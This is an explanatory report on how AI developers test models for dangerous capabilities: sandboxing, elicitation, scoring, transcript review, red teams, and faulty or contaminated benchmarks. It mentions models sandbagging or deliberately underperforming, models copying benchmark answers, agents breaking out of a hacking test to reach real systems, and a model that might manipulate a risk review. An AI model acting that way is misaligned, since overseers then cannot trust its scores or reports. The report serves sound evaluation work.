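In the weakest of Anthropic's automated biology tests, a model has to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and get past DNA suppliers' screening. The scorer applies five criteria to designs for 10 viruses. Mythos 5.1 met all five for one virus, and Anthropic's lower level of concern requires all 10. Every model compared got full marks on two criteria, whether a supplier could make the fragments and whether they would evade screening. The models differed on whether the fragments would assemble into something that works, which is where Anthropic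 trusts the scorer least. It may reject valid designs and pass others that would not produce a working virus. The only sure way to check a design would be to build the virus, so Anthropic plans to drop the test.

Scoring is easier when a task has a measurable result and a human baseline. To assess the risk of new weapons, Anthropic uses an RNA design challenge from Dyno Therapeutics that 57 leading people in the field have taken since 2018. Anthropic ran this test on the final version of Mythos 5.1, not the helpful-only version. Scores in the same system card can therefore come from different versions, and readers comparing them have to check which version produced each.

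#### Cybersecurity

Within a year, Anthropic's cyber tests have moved from puzzles to focus mostly on attacking real software. For Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, Anthropic grouped its tests by type of puzzle, such as web applications, cryptography and networks, and added Cybench. The four cyber tests in the Mythos 5.1 card are ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. Mythos 5.1 did substantially better on almost all of them than Claude Opus 5, released in July.

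The evaluation can still be automated after this change because the scorer can check a fact, such as whether the model's code ran on the target machine. A cyber range is harder to build because it needs several connected machines that must be restored to the same state before each attempt, but once built, it runs without supervision.

#### AI research

The AI research suite for Opus 4.5 had six tasks, including writing a compiler and training a language model. Tasks like these produce a numerical result, such as the speed of a program or the error rate of the trained model. The shared collection includes a broader test, in which a model must reproduce 20 published machine learning papers from scratch and a detailed rubric defines success. The collection's maintainers still describe this test as a work in progress.

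These tests provide less evidence about the threshold than they used to. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below its threshold because it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its own AI progress, and because the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. No set of 80 coding tasks could settle either point. Such a suite is still useful for identifying weak models.

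Tests that simulate people have a similar limit. In a test where the model runs an influence campaign, Mythos 5.1 scored within the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated (scores were too high to separate models) and the targets were simulated.

### Running the tasks in isolation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's real systems from a hacking test. Agents in such tests run their own commands, so Inspect runs the model outside the sandbox, sends each command it requests into the sandbox, and returns the output. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes three kinds of sandbox. Docker containers are the easiest to start with, Kubernetes manages large numbers of containers, and Proxmox runs full virtual machines, which isolate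 high-risk tests more strongly. The institute advises testers to consider separately which tools the model gets, how well the sandbox protects the computer it runs on, and what the sandbox can reach over the network.

METR runs Inspect tests on a platform called Hawk. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, a sandbox has no internet access unless the tester grants it. The API keys for the model stay outside the sandbox, so an agent that searches its own machine will not find them. A tester can also take the container that holds the answers off the network so the agent cannot read them.

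However, isolation can break a test. Attackers often begin by scanning a machine to see which of its ports, or points of connection, are open. In one of Hawk's stricter arrangements, all outside connections pass through an intermediary that accepts them before it has reached the target, so a scan shows every port as open. This would mislead even a model that is good at hacking, and evaluators would learn nothing about its skill from its failure. METR tells users to run tasks that need more network access under different settings. To catch such problems, a suite should include a known solution to each task and a script that runs it inside the finished sandbox before any model attempts the task, because the task is broken if the script fails.

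The company gives every attempt at a cyber task a fresh sandbox, so files left by one attempt can't help the next. If a run takes 40 minutes on average and the company can do 200 at once, the 6,000 runs take 20 hours.

### How much elicitation to apply

The company runs Heron-7 through the suite in two setups. In the standard setup, the model gets the same prompts, tools and limits as the last assessed checkpoint, so a higher score reflects an improvement in the model rather than in the tools. In the best setup, it gets whatever the company's staff have found to work best since that assessment, which gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could achieve.

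The limits on each attempt matter as much as the prompts. Dubois and colleagues allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, with no limit on time or the number of actions. A model that needs 60 messages to break into a machine would fail under the 30-message limit in Inspect's example. The company can choose its token limit by running 20 tasks at half a million tokens, then one million, then two. If the score is still rising at the highest limit, the company should raise the limit again, or at least report the score as a lower bound.

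#### The gaps in Anthropic's 2024 tests

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation, but said it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online post, doubted this statement. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy commented on the post that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have taken them across.

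This reasonably defended the decision, but not the tests. By Davidson and colleagues' estimates, leaving out step-by-step reasoning could by itself have used up Anthropic's entire sixfold safety buffer. The defence also works only for weak models. By November 2025, Opus 4.5 was just reaching Anthropic's alert threshold on one set of AI research tasks, and even a small loss in performance from poor elicitation would have kept it below that threshold.

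#### Elicitation in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, Anthropic's policy called for testing a version of the model without safety training. On at least one task, the company scored Opus 4.5 by its best attempt, a method not used in some tests a year earlier.

The 2026 reports deal with newer problems. Recent models can reason at length before answering, and users can set how much effort the models put in. Anthropic's virology question set did not support those settings, so the company updated it before testing Mythos 5.1. OpenAI and Irregular gave GPT-5.3-Codex generous settings and limits. Testers in 2026 are more likely to stop a capable agent too early or overlook that it has refused than to forget to ask for step-by-step reasoning, which many models now do anyway.

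### How many attempts to make

Because repeats cannot remove the luck in which tasks the company chose, their value soon runs out. Let n be the number of tasks and k the number of attempts at each. Let B be the variance between tasks (how much the model's true success rate differs from one task to the next) and W the average variance between attempts at the same task. The standard error of the average score is

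√((B + W/k) / n).

Suppose B is 0.15 and W is 0.10, which together give the variance of a model that succeeds half the time.

| Tasks | Attempts at each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 3.9 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.9 points |

After 10 attempts, further repeats hardly improve the average, so the company would do better to spend the money on new tasks. The best number of attempts depends on W, which a developer can estimate from a small trial. Abbas and colleagues developed statistical methods for choosing how often to repeat a test.

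Repeating a task is more valuable when a single success would be alarming. If Heron-7 fails one critical task 10 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail all 10 attempts about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). To rule out a rate of 5% with the same confidence, the company would need 59 failures in a row. It can save the extra attempts for the few tasks that correspond most closely to the capability threshold.

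The same 10 attempts also show what an attacker with fewer tries could expect. If c of them succeeded, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one success is

1 − C(10 − c, k) / C(10, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two successes in 10, an attacker who tries five times would succeed about 78% of the time, although the average for this task is only 20%.

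### Who marks the answer

A program is the best marker when a task has a definite answer, because it costs almost nothing to run and gives the same verdict every time. It can compare text, run the model's code against hidden checks, or look inside the sandbox after the attempt to see whether a file has changed. The limit on submissions should depend on how easily a model could guess the answer. Dubois and colleagues could allow unlimited submissions because a model can't realistically guess a long flag, but on a multiple-choice question with four options, that rule would let any model score 100% by trying each option.

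Free-form answers, such as a plan for growing a virus, have to be read to be graded, and a suite with thousands of runs usually uses another model to do this. In Inspect, the model under test grades its own answers unless the tester names a different grader. Testers should nearly always name one, because a model may miss its own mistakes.

Evaluators can also use a panel of model graders. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Model Grading*, a grade wins only if more than half of the panel gives it. If one of three graders returns an unreadable grade, the other two have to agree, or the answer gets no score. Three graders that are each right 90% of the time would reach the right majority grade about 97% of the time if their errors were independent (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). Errors are rarely independent, because models are trained on similar material and may all overrate the same confident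 but faulty plan.

People therefore still have to grade a sample. The company takes 100 biology answers, has two biologists grade them without seeing the grader model's grades, and measures how often the grades agree. Most disagreements should come from hard cases. If the grader model is consistently more lenient or stricter than the biologists, the company rewrites the grading instructions and grades all the answers again, which takes little work because the answers are saved in the logs.

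Which transcripts people check also matters. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes how Anthropic used a model grader to look for sandbagging. A researcher reviewed the sampled transcripts that the grader had flagged and found no explicit sandbagging. Reviewing flagged transcripts catches false alarms, but someone also has to read unflagged transcripts to find what the grader missed.

### Sorting the failed runs

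When the 6,000 runs are finished, the company has to decide which failures to attribute to the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* sets out how Inspect does this. Wrong answers, empty answers, answers in the wrong format and refusals that the scorer detects all count as failures. If the connection drops, a container fails or the scoring code has a bug, Inspect records an error and leaves the run out of the score. It also leaves out answers for which the grader gave no readable verdict.

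By default, Inspect stops the whole test after a single error. That would be impractical with 6,000 runs, so the company sets it to continue. In the best setup, the 100 cyber tasks produce 1,000 runs: 450 successes, 390 ordinary failures, 80 refusals and 80 technical errors. The alert threshold is 52%.

| How the company counts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except a success is a failure | 450 / 1,000 | 45% |
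| Leave out technical errors, as Inspect does | 450 / 920 | 49% |
| Leave out technical errors and refusals | 450 / 840 | 54% |
| Fix both problems and repeat the 160 runs, with 90 successes | 540 / 1,000 | 54% |

Heron-7 scores below the alert threshold in the first two rows and triggers the alert in the last two, although the model is the same. Repeating the runs is the best method because it replaces missing results with real ones. Leaving out refusals happens to give the same score here, but it would be misleading if Heron-7 mainly refused the tasks it was best at.

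Averaging can hide unreadable verdicts from the grader. Inspect normally averages the attempts at each task, then averages the tasks. If the verdict is unreadable for nine of ten attempts and the tenth is a success, the task gets full marks and the summary counts it as scored. The log still shows the nine attempts separately, so the company's report should count unscored attempts as well as unscored tasks.

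Some cases are harder to classify. If Heron-7 deletes a system file and its container crashes, the software reports a technical error even though the model caused it. Repeating the test automatically would give the model an extra attempt. The company needs written rules for such cases before it sees any scores, because Inspect's commands for finished tests let a user either exclude an attempt from the score or count it as an empty answer, which move the result in opposite directions.

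#### Faults that look like failures

Many faults never produce an error message. A task may have unclear instructions or lack a tool that the solution requires, and the model's failure then looks like any other. Testers can find these faults only in the transcripts, and CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* notes that the center's own tests produce too many transcripts for people to read them all.

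Keyword searches catch only some refusals. Dubois and colleagues searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" and found a few, but models refused in many other ways, and newer models used different wording from older ones. Testers now often use a model instead. METR's *Running Scout Scans* describes using one to check finished runs for broken environments and sandbagging, among other things. METR runs these scans with Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, which also lets testers compare a scanner's findings with examples that people have labelled. Testers should do this before relying on the scanner.

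Dubois and colleagues recommend that people read attempts that ran into a limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and attempts by models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. The company's staff read those and 150 randomly chosen failures. If none of the 150 was caused by a fault in the test, they can be 95% confident that such faults cause less than about 2% of all failures.

Staff also have to check successes for faults, such as a flag left in plain view, because reviewing only the failures tends to raise the score. A company that hopes to stay below its alert threshold has a motive to review only the successes, since that tends to lower the score.

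### Keeping scores comparable

A test changes whenever someone corrects a question, updates the grader or installs a new version of the software in the sandbox. The change Anthropic made to its virology question set shows how much this can matter. Anthropic ran two older models on both versions:

| Model | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

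Opus 5 was three points ahead on the old version and is four points behind on the new one. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and both models are far above the experts' average, so the change did not affect its conclusion. Such a change could affect a company that triggers a full assessment based on a measured gain over the last assessed model. If the company compared a new model's score on the new version with an old model's score on the old one, it could run an unnecessary full assessment or skip a necessary one.

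Anthropic was right to rerun the older models and publish both sets of scores. The company in the example makes this a rule. Every test has a version number that covers the questions, prompts, grader, limits and sandbox contents. If any of them changes, the company runs the last assessed checkpoint on the new version before it tests another model. It also keeps a small part of the suite unchanged as long as its scores are informative.

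### The report

The software drafts a report from the logs. For cybersecurity, Heron-7 scored 41% in the standard setup, compared with 33% for the last assessed checkpoint. Both attempted the same tasks, so the company can compare them task by task, which removes most of the chance variation due to task difficulty. In the best setup, Heron-7 scored 54%, with a standard error of four points. The newer prompts, tools and limits in that setup added 13 points to the standard score.

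The report also gives the checkpoint's fingerprint, describes how the low-refusal version differs from the checkpoint, and lists the version of every test. It includes how many runs failed for technical reasons, how many the company repeated, and who approved each score change. A reader could use this information to recalculate the 54% and see that the first count was 45%. Because 54% is above the alert threshold, the software sends the report and all the transcripts to the company's experts.

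## How red teams divide the work with automated tests

The experts who receive Heron-7's report know that the model passed the alert threshold in cybersecurity, but they don't yet know whether it could carry out a real attack. They can't find out by running the same 100 tasks again, so they have to try things the tasks don't cover and read what the model did when it failed.

How much of this a company can afford depends on the kind of assessment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which draws mainly on the practices of the forum's member companies, describes three kinds:

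- A relative capability assessment compares a model with earlier ones, mostly on automated benchmarks, and takes days.
- A bottleneck assessment looks for a skill whose absence currently stops people from doing severe harm, such as laboratory technique. It combines automated tests with manual ones and expert review, and takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the early results are worrying.
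- A threat simulation acts out a large part of the danger. Novices might attempt a harmless version of the laboratory work, some with the model and some without it.

Threat simulations are so expensive that the forum suggests running them periodically, rather than for every model, to assess the general level of risk. Between simulations, a company has to use the last one to interpret its automated scores. If novices with the previous model did no better than novices without it, a new model with similar scores probably wouldn't help them much either.

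### Who does what

| Role | Work | What a mistake can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modeller | Describes how an attack would happen and which step attackers find hardest | The suite measures a skill that attackers don't need |
| Test builder | Turns that step into tasks and a way of scoring them | A model passes without having the skill |
| Engineer | Prepares the checkpoint, runs the suite and sorts out technical failures | A fault in the test looks like a weak model |
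| Subject expert | Checks tasks, grades samples and probes the model | A plausible but useless plan gets full marks |
| Reviewer | Challenges the methods and conclusions | An error in the reasoning survives into the final report |
| Signatory | Approves the report and accepts the remaining risk | Nobody is accountable for the decision |

OpenAI has experts in the field develop its biology tests, which cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to its release. Its Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the tests. The staff who run the suite put the scores in a Capabilities Report, along with anything they noticed that should affect their interpretation, such as containers crashing. The group can also ask for an independent opinion from someone who knows the danger but isn't an AI expert, such as a virologist who can judge a plan for growing a virus.

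At Anthropic, subject experts both assess the risks and draft the risk report, so reviewers have an important role. For one such report, Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR each wrote a review, with access to unpublished evidence. Both agreed with the overall level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Their criticism led Anthropic to substantially revise its threat models, which are the first step of the process.

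### From an expert's finding to a standing test

Besides checking the suite's results, experts can extend it, because a program can often repeat what a person has discovered.

Suppose a security researcher spends two days with Heron-7 and notices that it is unusually good at comparing two versions of a program to work out which flaw an update fixed. Attackers do this to target people who haven't installed the update yet. No task in the suite covers it, so the company adds one:

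1. The researcher repeats the attempt ten times in fresh sandboxes, since a single success could be luck. Heron-7 succeeds six times.
2. A test builder picks 12 updates that came out after the model's training data ends, so that it can't have memorised the flaws. The model gets both versions of each program and has to find an input that crashes only the old one, which a script can check.
3. An engineer runs a known solution to each task, then tests the last assessed checkpoint. If that checkpoint does as well as Heron-7, the ability isn't new and the company overlooked it last time.
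4. The tasks join the suite under a new version number. The researcher moves on to something a script can't score, such as how the model chooses targets while a human defender reacts.

The automated version loses some of what the researcher saw. She could tell when the model was nearly right and give it a hint, as a skilled attacker would, but the script tests the model without help. The test builder can recover some of this information by adding a version with hints or giving partial credit for finding the changed code and identifying the flaw. The Frontier Model Forum notes that partial credit may also give earlier warning, because scores can rise before the model completes a whole task.

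The new tasks will also eventually stop being useful. Later models may learn the answers in training, as OpenAI suspected when Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, or become good enough to solve all 12. The company therefore needs experts to keep looking for new tasks even when the suite triggers no alert.

### When people overturn a score

Reading transcripts can change how people interpret an automated result. Dubois and colleagues traced low Cybench scores to refusals, which meant the scores were not good evidence that the models lacked the skill. If the team had relied on its keyword search alone, it might have concluded that refusals were rare and the models were weak.

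An audit at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how large the effect can be. AISI usually reports the share of attempts that succeed, which can hide important differences when used alone, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes how two AISI researchers audited 6,390 transcripts with automated tools and found a model that had refused roughly 30% of its tasks. The model had submitted its refusals through the answer tool, so a scorer could easily mistake them for wrong answers. Such a model can't score above about 70%, however capable it is. If it solved 42% of all the tasks, it solved 60% of those it attempted, which is above Heron's 52% alert threshold.

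Human judgement can also override a high score. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. This is thin evidence, because even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random and all of them had agreed, about one in six of their colleagues could still have disagreed (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). A red team would also have had the model attempt the work instead of collecting opinions about whether it could.

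### AI models as testers

Companies can use AI models for much of the work that used to require people. A model can write new tasks quickly. In the Heron example, it could find 50 more software updates and draft the scripts that check the answers. An engineer would still have to run a known solution to each task, and an expert would have to confirm that the task tests the intended skill. The company should use a different model from the one it is testing, because the model being tested might favour tasks it already knows how to solve.

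Models can also probe other models. For example, Anthropic has an automated system for getting around its own biological and chemical safeguards. OpenAI's framework suggests measuring both automated and expert red-teaming by their success relative to the resources they use. These methods test safeguards, but in a capability evaluation, a probing model could try hundreds of prompts and tools to raise the score on a task that someone has already defined. It is less clear that this would uncover an ability nobody had asked about, like the one the researcher noticed in Heron-7.

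In published work, AI is most commonly used to read transcripts. CAISI, for example, built a system in which AI reviewers search its transcripts for cheating.

#### How often AI readers are wrong

Mohl and colleagues tested AI readers, or scanners, against human judgement in July 2026. They built scanners for four faults that can make a test misleading:

- The model can see the answer or find it without doing the task.
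- A tool or other part of the environment is broken.
- The model can pass by guessing.
- The instructions don't make clear what form the answer should take.

Five people graded 770 transcripts from zero (no evidence of a fault) to three (a fault that changes whether the model passes). The team used these grades to improve the scanners' instructions. Because real transcripts contained few clear faults, it also created artificial ones. It then froze the scanners and compared their results with human grades on another 742 transcripts without artificial faults, drawn from five benchmarks, including CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses in its cyber suite. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the scanning.

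The scanners found verified problems in five widely used benchmarks, some of which would have been difficult or impossible for the human reviewers to find unaided. The scanners also missed cases, and their performance varied substantially with the benchmark, the type of fault and the model. A company therefore can't assume that a scanner's error rate on one test applies to another.

For planning, Mohl and colleagues made the conservative assumption that a scanner catches 50% of faulty transcripts and a person catches 80%. If 5% of transcripts are faulty and a reader catches a share s of them, the chance of finding none in n transcripts is

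(1 − 0.05s)ⁿ.

That chance falls to 5% once a person has read 74 transcripts or a scanner has read 119, close to the minimums of about 75 and 120 that the team calculated. A scanner that misses half the faults can therefore still show that a benchmark is mostly sound, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a particular transcript is sound.

The study may overstate the scanners' performance for two reasons. The human graders could see the scanners' verdicts on the final set, which may have influenced their own. The two models used as scanners also produced many of the transcripts, so some scanners were evaluating output from the same model. The study may also understate what scanners can do, because the team did not try to get the best possible performance from them.

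Full transcripts seem to help automated auditors find flaws in benchmarks. Mohl and colleagues cite BenchGuard, an auditor that found 83.3% of the flaws in a scientific benchmark without transcripts and 91.7% with them. The benefit was inconsistent on another benchmark, where only summaries of the transcripts were available.

Automated judges can miss subtle problems. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for answers that don't follow from a model's written reasoning. The researchers tried three AI models as judges, and at least one returned well-formed verdicts but missed many of the subtler inconsistencies. *Transect* (2026), which describes a tool for analysing long transcripts, points out that agreement between judgements can show that they are reliable but not that they are correct. Showing that they are correct requires comparing them with the truth,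 usually taken to be an expert's verdict.

Anthropic has also asked a model to review its conclusions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an instance of Claude Mythos 5 reviewed the August 2026 risk report with access to the company's Slack channels, internal documents and code. A model can check far more of this material than a human reviewer could, which makes its review a useful addition to human review. It is a poor replacement, though, because the report covers the risks from Anthropic's own models, including the risk that they might deceive the company. Anthropic's policy recommends very high standards of evidence once AI does much of the analysis behind risk assessments, since a capable model might manipulate that evidence.

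### How much people have to read

Heron-7's 100 cyber tasks, each attempted ten times in each of two setups, produced 2,000 transcripts. If a scanner flags 3% of them, the experts have 60 to read. At ten minutes each, that takes 10 hours per checkpoint. Reading all 2,000 would take 333 hours, or about two months of full-time work.

| Share flagged | Transcripts to read | Hours with one reader | Hours with two readers |
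|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 3% | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| 10% | 200 | 33 | 67 |

One reader is enough for a factual question, such as whether the model's code ran. AISI advises that testers may need several readers for judgements, such as whether an answer was harmful, to account for bias and disagreement.

In ten minutes, the expert can check the flagged passage and what happened around it, but can't closely read the whole transcript, which AISI estimates contains dozens of pages of text. *Transect*'s software makes checking easier by dividing a run into phases and linking each part of its account to the original text.

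The 10 hours also cover only what the scanner flagged. Suppose 60 of the 2,000 transcripts contain a serious problem and the scanner catches half of them. The other 30 are among the 1,940 it didn't flag. If the experts spend another 10 hours reading 60 of those 1,940, chosen at random, they have about a 61% chance of finding at least one problem. To raise the chance to 95%, they would have to read about 190, which would take roughly 32 hours.

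Reading the flagged transcripts from one checkpoint a week takes a quarter of an expert's working time. At four checkpoints a week, it becomes a full-time job and leaves nobody to probe the model. A company that tests this often could read only the flagged transcripts for most checkpoints and add a large random sample when a score is close to the alert threshold.

### How close testers should be to developers

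People who want to release a model have a reason to find it safe. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most frontier developers keep their assessment teams separate from the teams that build models. Some also appoint methodology reviewers or keep testers apart from the final decision-makers, which protects the testers from pressure to finish a project. Separation also protects the tests, because developers who know the tasks may train a model on them, even by accident.

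Testers need help from the developers, who often know which prompts and tools work best with a model. Without it, a separate team may get a low score that doesn't reflect the model's ability. The forum describes research and assessment teams working together to identify training runs that could bring a large jump in ability. Some developers have begun to build dashboards that would show such jumps during training. Developers can also help explain an unexpectedly low score, which may come from a faulty setup or from the model deliberately doing badly.

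The 16 employees Anthropic surveyed about Opus 4.6 were well placed to judge whether the model could do junior research at the company, but they were judging their own employer's model. Anthropic has since dropped its requirement for separate internal reviewers, which makes it easier for the same group to produce the evidence and approve the reasoning.

A company can get much of the benefit of both arrangements if developers help with the tests but don't control the results. Developers could suggest any change that might raise a dangerous-capability score, such as a better prompt or a higher token limit. The testers would have to approve any change that might lower the score, such as dropping a task the model passed. They would also keep some tasks secret and report to someone who isn't responsible for the release date.

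The forum also suggests that testers could write down their methods and scoring criteria before they start, which makes it harder to change the criteria after an unwelcome result. It warns that this can be too rigid, since evaluators often discover a test's flaws only while running it. The company could allow changes to the plan if the testers record the reason and publish the results under both versions.

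None of this helps much if the testers get the model too late. The forum says they need reliable access, enough computing power and time to investigate unexpected findings. If a bottleneck assessment takes two weeks and the testers receive the final checkpoint three days before release, they can run the automated suite but have little time to follow up on the results.

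## Checking whether the scores can be trusted

Even testers with plenty of time can get a wrong score, because the test itself may be faulty. Some faults lower the score and hide a dangerous ability, while others raise it.

### Tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, turned out to be faulty even after OpenAI had cleaned it up. In 2024, the company had engineers review 1,699 problems from an older test, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. Every problem comes from a bug reported in an open-source Python project. The model gets the bug report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It succeeds if the new code passes hidden tests.

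By early 2026, progress on the test seemed to have slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company looked for the reason. It picked 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

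- In 35.5%, the hidden tests required a detail that the description didn't mention. One problem was solvable only if the model happened to give a new function the name "get_annotation".
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One set of tests covered three bugs, but the description mentioned only one.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

OpenAI audited the problems most likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. Even so, the audit found 82 faulty problems, or 16% of all 500. If no model could solve those 82 and the rest were sound, the highest possible score would be about 84%. A model scoring 80.9% would then have solved nearly every solvable problem, so the slower rise in scores was weak evidence that models were improving more slowly.

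A few impossible problems in a test can keep a model below an alert threshold. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21 of Anthropic's 45 hard programming problems, just under the alert threshold of half. If four of the 45 had been impossible, it would have solved 21 of the remaining 41, which is more than half.

Running a known solution catches broken software, but it misses this kind of fault because the tests were built around that solution. To find the fault, testers need several correct solutions that people wrote independently, or engineers who read the problems that capable models keep failing. After removing the faulty problems, testers also have to rescore earlier models.

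#### The replacement had the same problem

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The company then audited that test too, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents examined the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the full set). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, which gave a count of 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

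Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher. In the online discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a participant reported auditing the whole set and finding that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's category is broader because it also includes tasks that are too easy to pass. According to the engineers, 9.4% of all tasks were faulty mainly because their tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass.

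The best score on SWE-Bench Pro is suspicious. The AI-assisted review classed about 23% of the tasks as broken, not counting those whose tests checked too little. A model that failed all of the broken tasks and passed everything else would score 77%, but the best model scored 80.3%. Some of the broken tasks may have been solvable after all, or models may have guessed the hidden requirements or found the answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

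### Answers the model has already seen

A model can also pass a test because its training data contained the answers, which testers call contamination. Anyone can download the projects behind SWE-bench Verified, and AI developers often train models on them. To check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning showed that it remembered a required setting from the project's release notes.

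Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test "Flawed". Its combination of faults makes scores particularly hard to interpret, because a model that remembers the answers can pass a problem that an equally capable model would fail if it hadn't seen the answers in training.

Contamination matters less when a developer is trying to rule out danger, because a model that scores low despite having seen the answers is probably weak. Triggers that depend on a measured gain are more vulnerable. If contamination inflated the score of the last fully assessed checkpoint, a new model could be much more capable without appearing to improve, and so would not trigger a full assessment.

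The best way to keep a model from seeing the answers in advance is to write new tasks and keep them private. For tasks that have to be public, OpenAI recommends putting them behind a password and adding a unique marker string that developers can use to filter them out of training data. A tester can also compare the model's scores on tasks published before and after its training data ends. If the older tasks are no easier for people but the model does much better on them, it has probably seen some of the answers.

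### Tests that every model passes

Once most new models pass a test, it is saturated and no longer helps to rule out danger. This can happen quickly. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so a developer that based an alert threshold on it might have needed a new test within a year.

Saturation is easiest to see in the scores of several successive models. If the last three scored 88%, 91% and 90%, the differences may be due to luck or a few faulty tasks, even if the newest model is far more capable than the oldest. Raising the alert threshold to 95% doesn't help, because the tasks that models still fail may be the broken ones. Instead, a developer could keep a reserve of tasks that its current best model solves less than a fifth of the time, and move them into the suite as scores rise.

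### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR's time-horizon tests show what happens when even the hardest tasks become too easy for a model. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not the model. METR usually measures this by paying professionals to attempt the task and averaging the times of those who succeed.

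To calculate the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's results on tasks of different lengths. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where h is the 50% time horizon and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

The horizon is an average, so a model may be able to do some much longer tasks reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third on every attempt and failed about a third on every attempt. A developer therefore can't tell from the horizon whether a model can do a specific dangerous task.

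The result also depends on which tasks METR includes. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and corrected or removed existing tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. GPT-5 would have been below a three-hour alert threshold on the old suite and above it on the new one. A company that sets a threshold in hours should therefore specify the suite and its version.

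#### Running out of long tasks

The January suite had 31 tasks that would take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new suite as "nearly saturated".

To set lower and upper limits on a model's ability, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could not set a tight upper limit. Its estimate was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

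METR could only estimate the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or longer. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

Suppose a company considers a model dangerous at a horizon of 40 hours. The estimates of 12 and 16 hours are far below that, but both intervals include 40 hours, so neither result rules out a horizon that long. Reporting only the estimate would be truthful but could give readers a false sense of safety.

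Longer tasks solve the problem only for a while. If horizons double every four months, they will grow from 16 hours to 64 in eight months. Timing three people on each of 30 tasks of that length would take 5,760 hours, or about three years of one person's full-time work. Testers can build the suite faster by estimating how long the tasks take people, but any errors in those estimates will carry over into the measured horizon.

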